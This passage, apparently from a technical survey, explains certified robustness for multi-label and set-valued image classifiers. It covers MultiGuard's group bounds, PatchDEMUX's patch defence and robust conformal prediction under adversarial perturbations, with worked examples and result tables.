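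For step 5, the certifier bounds the labels in L both individually and as a group. The highest of several numbers is at least their average, so if a group keeps most of its votes, at least one label in it must still have many votes.

The single-label lemma also assumes that the classifier either returns a label or doesn't, and that each copy contributes one vote. When the base classifier returns several labels, one copy can vote for two members of a group. The MultiGuard proof therefore uses a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma for several functions. In effect, each copy contributes the fraction of its k′ votes that went to the group, which is always between 0 and 1.

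The highway photograph shows how much the joint argument can add. The table uses the same probabilities as before, with k′ = 1 and L = {highway, pasture}.

| Guarantee | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| "Highway" stays in first place | 0 |
| The label in first place is "highway" or "pasture" | 0.47 |
| Both labels stay in the top two | 0.32 |
| At least one of the two stays in the top two | 0.67 |

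Neither label can be certified to stay in first place on its own, but we can certify that one of the two will be first, because "river" would have to overtake both. At a distance of 0.47, the two labels together have at least 64% of the votes, so one of them has at least 32%, and "river" can't have more than 32%.

The theorem does not require L to contain true labels. If L is an affinity set and k = e = 1, the certificate proves that the top label stays inside the affinity set, the same guarantee Marzari and colleagues obtain from output bounds. If L is the top-k set at x and e = k, it proves top-k robustness. With a smaller e, it proves only that at least e of those k labels stay in the top k. A certifier that uses votes to choose L should take them from a separate batch of noisy copies, as AdaptiveCertify does, or compute bounds that hold for every possible choice of L.

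### MultiGuard's results

Jia and colleagues tested the method on three collections of photographs. The example they report in most detail is VOC 2007, which has 20 classes and an average of 2.5 objects per image. They used 500 test images, 1,000 noisy copies of each, σ = 0.5, k′ = 1 and k = 3. Their scores turn e into three familiar measures:

- Certified precision is e/k, the share of predicted labels that must be correct under any attack within R.
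- Certified recall is e divided by the number of true labels, or the share of true labels that must survive.
- Certified F1 combines the two as 2e divided by the sum of k and the number of true labels.

| Certificate, at R = 0.5 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier top-k theorem, one true label at a time | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without group bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
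| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

The group bounds account for the whole improvement. Without them, MultiGuard does slightly worse than the earlier theorem, which adds up the rival labels' probabilities.

The precision looks low partly because k is fixed at 3, so an image with one true label can't score above a third even with a perfect classifier. A precision of 31.3% means that, on average, 0.94 true labels per image are guaranteed to remain among the three predicted, compared with 0.73 under the earlier theorem.

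Increasing k raises certified recall but lowers precision without an attack, because more of the predictions are wrong. Increasing k′ improves the scores without an attack but makes them fall faster as R grows, since an attacker can then influence several votes in each copy.

The number e does not identify which labels survive. If a bag contains a knife and a laptop, a certificate with e = 1 still holds if an attacker removes "knife", as long as "laptop" stays. An operator who cares about knives should therefore certify L = {knife} by itself rather than rely on a high certified recall averaged over all labels.

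*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) adapts multi-label smoothing to watermarks hidden in images. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025), a statistics paper, gives a related guarantee without noise. It proposes an "inflated" top-k set, which includes a few extra items when there is a near tie. If two lists of scores differ by less than ε in the ℓ2 norm, their inflated sets share at least k items. The logits of a 1-Lipschitz network never move further than its input, so the inflated sets for any two images less than ε apart would also share at least k labels. Such a classifier would never have to reject an image, but it would return more labels when there is a near tie, and the shared labels might still be wrong.

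### One yes-or-no question per label

MultiGuard always returns k labels, however many objects an image contains. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, so the number of labels can vary. Like CostCert, it defends against patch attacks.

PatchDEMUX takes an existing certified defence for ordinary classifiers and applies it to each question. The experiments use PatchCleanser, which hides different parts of the image with a set of masks. Wherever the patch is, at least one of the masks covers it.

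For each test image, the certifier checks whether the correct answer to each question holds against every possible patch. It then counts three kinds of label:

- A label that is present and certified is a guaranteed true positive.
- A label that is present but not certified counts as missed, or a false negative.
- A label that is absent but not certified counts as wrongly added, or a false positive.

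Certified recall is the number of true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Certified precision replaces the false negatives in the denominator with false positives. Both are worst-case figures. Computing them requires the true labels, so this certifier is used for evaluation rather than for deciding whether to accept a new image.

Treating the questions separately has the same drawback as certifying true labels one at a time. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an image with a dog, a bicycle and people. A patch in the bottom left corner might hide the dog or the bicycle from the classifier, and a patch near the top might hide the people. None of the three labels has a certificate, so certified recall is 0. But a single patch can't be in both places, so the classifier still predicts at least one of the labels, and recall is at least one third.

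The tighter, location-aware method lists the dangerous patch positions for each uncertified label. It then finds the position where a patch endangers the most labels, and one patch can remove at most that many. A similar count limits the number it can add. As with MultiGuard's group bounds, the improvement comes from considering several labels together, and the result doesn't show which labels survive.

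A multi-label classifier predicts each label whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the true labels but also adds more false ones. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall. The table gives average precision for a transformer with patches that cover about 2% of the image.

| Setting | MS-COCO (80 classes) | PASCAL VOC (20 classes) |
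|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| No attack, with PatchDEMUX | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| Certified, each label separately | 41.8% | |
| Certified, location-aware | 44.9% | |
| Best certified result reported | 44.9% | 56.0% |

The defence lowers performance only slightly when there is no attack, but on MS-COCO the certified score is about half the score without an attack. Jacob and colleagues attribute the gap to small objects, which PatchCleanser's masks can hide completely. The location-aware method helps most at intermediate recall levels. At a certified recall of 50%, it raises certified precision from 51.0% to 56.0%, while at a recall of 25%, precision is above 95% with either method.

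Certified average precision depends heavily on patch size. With patches covering 32% of the image, it is close to zero on MS-COCO, although average precision without an attack is still about 70%. Reducing the number of masks from 36 to 16 saves computation and lowers average precision by at most two percentage points.

### Labels kept and labels added

Guaranteeing that some true labels stay in the predicted set does not guarantee that the whole set stays the same. Suppose the luggage scanner returns three labels for a bag that contains a knife and a laptop. A MultiGuard certificate with e = 2 guarantees that both of those labels stay in the set, but an attacker can still choose the third. The attacker could make it "bomb", which might close the airport, rather than something harmless such as "toy".

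Top-3 robustness keeps new labels out of the top three. However, the certificate shows only that the set is stable, not that it is correct, so "bomb" may have been in it from the start. If "bomb" already ranks second, an attacker may also be able to widen an RTK classifier's answer from {laptop} to the nested set {laptop, bomb}.

Ruling out a harmful label therefore needs its own certificate. PatchDEMUX provides one when it certifies the answer "no" for that label. The MultiGuard theorem can do the same if L contains every label except the harmful one and e = k, because other labels then fill all k places. In the highway example, this keeps "forest" out of the top two within a radius of 0.48. But the certificate fails whenever the harmful label is already a plausible answer.

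Outside classification, *TrajRS* (2026) draws a similar distinction for systems that predict several possible paths for a pedestrian. One certificate requires at least one predicted path to stay within a set distance of the pedestrian's actual path, and the other requires every predicted path to do so. Any noisy copy that meets the second condition also meets the first, so the second certificate's radius can't be larger than the first's.

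## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage under attack

Conformal prediction works with any classifier and returns label sets that are guaranteed to contain the true label for a stated share of new images, though not for any particular image. None of the certificates described so far can give this guarantee. The user sets a threshold using labelled images the classifier has not seen, and the method returns every label whose score meets it.

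### A threshold from held-out images

The method first gives each label a score for how poorly it fits the image. A common choice is

s(x, y) = 1 − the probability that the classifier gives to label y.

The user then chooses an acceptable error rate α and sets aside n labelled images as the calibration set. A program computes the score of each image's recorded label and sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number. The prediction set of a new image contains every label whose score is at most q.

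Suppose nine calibration images have the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. For α = 0.2, q is the score in place 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.60, so a label needs a probability of at least 40% to enter the prediction set. If a photograph of a highway crossing a pasture gets 48% for "highway", 44% for "pasture", 6% for "river" and 2% for "forest", its prediction set is {highway, pasture}.

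If the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its true label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. With probability 80% it is one of the eight lowest, and is therefore at most 0.60. In general, the probability that the set contains the true label, called its coverage, is at least 1 − α. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

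The probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new images. With 100 calibration images and a target of 90%, the actual coverage typically varies by about three percentage points from one calibration set to another. With 4,500 images, it varies by less than half a point.

### Why an attack breaks the guarantee

The counting argument fails if someone alters the new image to raise the score of its true label, because that score is then more likely to land in the last places. Suppose a perturbation within the ε-ball can change any label's probability by up to 10 percentage points. An attacker might change the highway photograph's probabilities to 38% for "highway" and 54% for "pasture". The prediction set then shrinks to {pasture}, which is a miss if the recorded label is "highway".

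The remedy is to raise the threshold by the largest possible change, M:

1. With probability at least 1 − α, the true label's score on the original image is at most q.
2. An attack can raise this score by at most M.
3. The score on the attacked image is then at most q + M, so a set with this threshold still contains the true label.

In the example, the threshold rises to 0.70, so a label needs a probability of only 30%, and the attacked photograph gets both labels again. The program can't tell which images were attacked, so it applies the higher threshold to all of them, and unattacked images get larger sets too. The methods below differ mainly in how tightly they bound M.

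### Smoothed scores

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first robust version, which uses randomized smoothing. This method averages a label's score over noisy copies of the image and applies the inverse normal distribution function Φ⁻¹ to the average. The result changes by at most M = ε/σ within the ball, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

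Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a gap in this guarantee. The bound applies to the exact average over all possible noise, but a program can only estimate that average from a sample, and the original method did not correct for the estimation error. Correcting for it directly is difficult because the threshold depends on every calibration image. If each of 10,000 estimates has a 99.9% chance of being within its error bound, the chance that all of them are within their bounds is less than one in 20,000.

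They solve this by using the sample average itself as the score. Calibration images and new images then have the same kind of random error, so the counting argument still works. Only the step from the original image to the attacked one requires error bounds, one for each of the two images.

This correction makes the guarantee valid but enlarges the prediction sets. With 256 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001 per bound, each error allowance is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε/σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.60 rises to 0.97, and any threshold above about 0.64 rises past 1, so the prediction set includes every label. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the corrected method returned all 100 labels on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

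They made the sets smaller by transforming the scores. Raising the threshold adds few labels if few scores lie just above it, so they first replaced each score with its rank among the scores of 500 further held-out images. They then applied a steep curve that pushed ranks below 0.9 towards 0 and ranks above 0.9 towards 1. On ImageNet, this transformation and a tighter error bound reduced the average set to 59.1 labels at ε = 0.25. On CIFAR-100, the average set fell to 26.1 labels at ε = 0.125, and to 18.3 with a network trained for the purpose.

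### One certificate for all images

The later paper *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) also smooths the scores, but bounds them using their whole distribution over the noisy copies, not just the average. It still needs many copies. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) replaces the average with a count. A label enters the set if its probability reaches a cut-off, determined from the calibration images, in at least a fraction p of the noisy copies.

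An attack cannot reduce the share from p to below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), by the same bound as in the top-k certificate. For p = 0.6, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, this is 0.40, so the robust version requires 40% of the copies instead of 60%. The calculation doesn't depend on the image or the label, so a program needs to do it only once.

Counts also have tighter error bounds than averages. On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski obtained small sets with about 150 copies per image, while the 2024 method's sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000. The difference matters more with many labels, because the permitted failure probability must be divided among all the labels and calibration images. On ImageNet, with 2,000 copies and 90% coverage, the 2024 method returned all 1,000 labels once Zargarbashi and Bojchevski corrected for sampling error. Its published ImageNet results omitted this correction, so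 they hold only in the limit of infinitely many copies.

### Bounds from a verifier

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* uses a neural network verifier to bound the scores instead of adding noise. This works for any norm the verifier supports, and in two ways:

- At test time, the verifier finds the lowest score each label could have within ε of the image it receives. The original image lies in that ball, so this bound is no higher than the original score, and the ordinary threshold still works.
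- At calibration time, the verifier finds the highest score each recorded label could have within ε of its image. These worst-case scores give a higher threshold, and new images need no verification.

The second option is faster in use but needs recalibrating whenever ε changes. On the CIFAR-100 network, the verifier took about seven seconds per image.

The paper compares both with smoothing at ε = 0.02 and a target coverage of 90%. The researchers attacked every test image before computing its set.

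| Method | CIFAR-100: coverage | Labels per set | Tiny-ImageNet: coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 89.0% | 6.7 | 88.6% | 38.2 |
| Corrected smoothing | 100% | 100 | 100% | 200 |
| Corrected smoothing, reshaped scores | 92.5% | 26.4 | 93.1% | 90.6 |
| Verifier at test time | 97.1% | 22.5 | 95.8% | 72.5 |
| Verifier at calibration time | 98.3% | 23.7 | 96.5% | 77.8 |

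The attack lowered the coverage of ordinary prediction sets on CIFAR-100 to only one percentage point below the target, yet guaranteeing coverage more than tripled the size of the sets. Part of the increase comes from loose bounds, since the verified sets contained the true label far more often than required. A stronger attack might also lower coverage further, and larger perturbations do. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that coverage for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network quickly fell close to zero as the attack distance grew.

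The results for reshaped scores depended heavily on the extra held-out images. The prediction sets were reasonably small in some of the 50 random splits of the data and contained every label in others.

### Bounds from a Lipschitz network

If the network's Lipschitz constant is known, M needs no verifier or noise. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, pass each logit through a sigmoid, a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and subtract the result from 1 to get the score. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/(4T), where T is a setting that stretches the curve. For a network whose logits each change at a rate of at most 1,

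M = ε / (4T).

M is the same for every image, so raising the threshold gives the same sets as lowering the test scores. The method takes one pass through the network, like ordinary conformal prediction.

On ImageNet at ε = 0.02, the sets contained 111 labels on average and covered the true label 97.4% of the time, against a target of 90%. The 2024 smoothing method, with 1,024 noisy copies, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Lipschitz network.

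Massena and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the alternatives, but they did not run the reshaped scores of Yan and colleagues on ImageNet. The published figures for that method look better:

| Method | Dataset | ε | Labels per set | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, with special training | CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 18.3 | 0.37 |
| *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* | CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 22.5 | 0.32 |
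| Yan and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.25 | 59.1 | 0.41 |
| Massena and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.02 | 111.0 | 0.32 |

The last column applies AdaptiveCertify's information score to a correct set of the average size. On both datasets, smoothing gave smaller sets at a distance at least six times as large. The networks also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. For example, the ImageNet network that Yan and colleagues used was trained on noisy images, while the verifier experiments used networks with no robust training. Smoothing also took 256 passes per image, while the Lipschitz network took one.

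All of these sets are large. A user who receives 59 labels for an ImageNet photograph learns something but can hardly act on it. In the sample of certified multi-label answers from the RT5 network on CIFAR-100, at ε = 0.141, the sets averaged 2.7 labels and a score of 0.79. However, that sample excluded rejections and errors, whereas the conformal averages include the images that were hardest for the network to classify.

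### Measuring the damage instead of enlarging the sets

A user who can't accept large sets can keep the ordinary prediction sets and calculate how far an attack could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues do this with a second held-out batch of labelled images. They count the images whose true label stays in the prediction set for every perturbation in the ε-ball, then subtract an allowance for chance.

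The CIFAR-10 experiment used 5,000 such images and a failure probability of one in 10,000. If 4,000 of the images passed at some ε, the guaranteed coverage under attack would be about 77%. The guarantee holds for every ε at once, so the user can see how coverage declines as the attacker gets stronger.

The second set has to be separate from the calibration images. Gendler and colleagues had given a similar bound that reused the calibration images, but Massena and colleagues point out a mistake in the proof. The proof treats the bound as a fixed number, even though the bound depends on the calibration images through the same threshold it is supposed to test.

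### Coverage compared with stability

An RTK certificate proves that the label set for a particular image is stable, but not that it is correct. Conformal sets are correct for a stated share of images, without any indication of which ones. For example, if 1% of the bags that pass through a luggage scanner contain a knife, the scanner could achieve 90% coverage without ever including "knife" in a set. The operator would have to calibrate separately on bags with knives to guarantee coverage for them.

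Robust conformal sets do have some stability at each image when M is a fixed bound, as it is for a Lipschitz network. An attack can then change a label's score by at most M. A label in the ordinary set of the original image has an original score of at most q, so it stays in the robust set of every attacked version. A label can enter the robust set of an attacked version only if its original score is at most q + 2M.

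With q = 0.60 and M = 0.1, labels with an original probability of at least 40% always stay in the set, and labels below 20% never enter it. An attacker can add or remove only the labels in between. The highway photograph has no such labels, so every version of it within ε gets the set {highway, pasture}. Both methods therefore rely on a gap between the labels in the set and those outside it. An RTK classifier can use a gap after any of the first K places, whereas a conformal classifier needs one around a threshold that is the same for all images.

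For an unclear image, an RTK classifier returns ⊥ if it finds no suitable gap, while a conformal classifier usually returns more labels, or none if every label falls short of the threshold. The user may have to deal with a long list, which an attacker may be able to make longer.

If a classifier can reject inputs, an attacker can instead make it withhold its answer. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) certifies two distances for a classifier that rejects uncertain inputs. Within the first, the classifier gives the same answer and stays confident. Within the second, it may become uncertain, but it will not confidently give a different answer. On CIFAR-10, the second distance was up to 21% larger than the certified distance of a classifier that can't reject.

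An RTK certificate needs no labelled data after training, and it remains valid when the classifier receives a different kind of image. If a satellite classifier trained on European farmland is given photographs of rice terraces, it may reject more images and give more wrong answers, but its certificates are still correct statements about the network. Conformal coverage can fail entirely, because the new images don't come from the same source as the calibration set. Robust conformal prediction protects against a change of up to ε in each image, far less than the difference between a wheat field and a rice terrace.

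### What coverage means when several labels are right

Coverage concerns only the label recorded in the dataset. A conformal set for the highway photograph may contain both valid labels, but the guarantee does not require both. Networks can learn which of several valid labels annotators tend to record, so a network might give "highway" 90% and "pasture" 8%. The set {highway} then satisfies the guarantee whenever the recorded label is "highway".

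Researchers usually compare methods by average set size, which favours leaving out the second label. The training method of Yan and colleagues rewards the network for including the recorded label and penalises it for sets above a chosen size. On a photograph with several subjects, this can exclude correct labels. RTK training, by contrast, can allow a near tie between two valid labels.

Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of ImageNet's recorded labels to be wrong. If so, prediction sets that cover 90% of the recorded labels must include an incorrect recorded label on at least about 2% of the images.

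When annotators disagree, the guarantee depends on how the dataset settles the disagreement. Suppose that for every image in a collection, 60% of annotators would say "highway" and 40% "pasture", and that the classifier gives exactly these probabilities. There are three ways to calibrate it for 90% coverage:

| Label used for calibration | Threshold q | Prediction set | What the guarantee covers |
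|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's choice | 0.40 | {highway} | The majority's choice |
| The choice of one random annotator per image | 0.60 | {highway, pasture} | A random annotator's choice |
| Every valid label | 0.60 | {highway, pasture} | All valid labels together |

A prediction set calibrated on the majority's choice always contains that choice, but it contains a random annotator's label only 60% of the time. The second method corrects this, though if a collection has few ambiguous images, it could still leave "pasture" out of the sets for most of them and reach 90% coverage.

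The third method comes closest to the purpose of relaxed robustness. It gives each calibration image the highest score among its valid labels, so an image counts as covered only if all of them are in the set. The counting argument works for any score, and the allowance for attacks still applies because if no label's score can rise by more than M, neither can the highest of them. This method needs calibration images with complete labels, such as the relabelled ImageNet validation set, and its sets are never smaller than those calibrated on one valid label per image. The guarantee is still an average, so the sets for up to 10% of images may omit at least one valid label.
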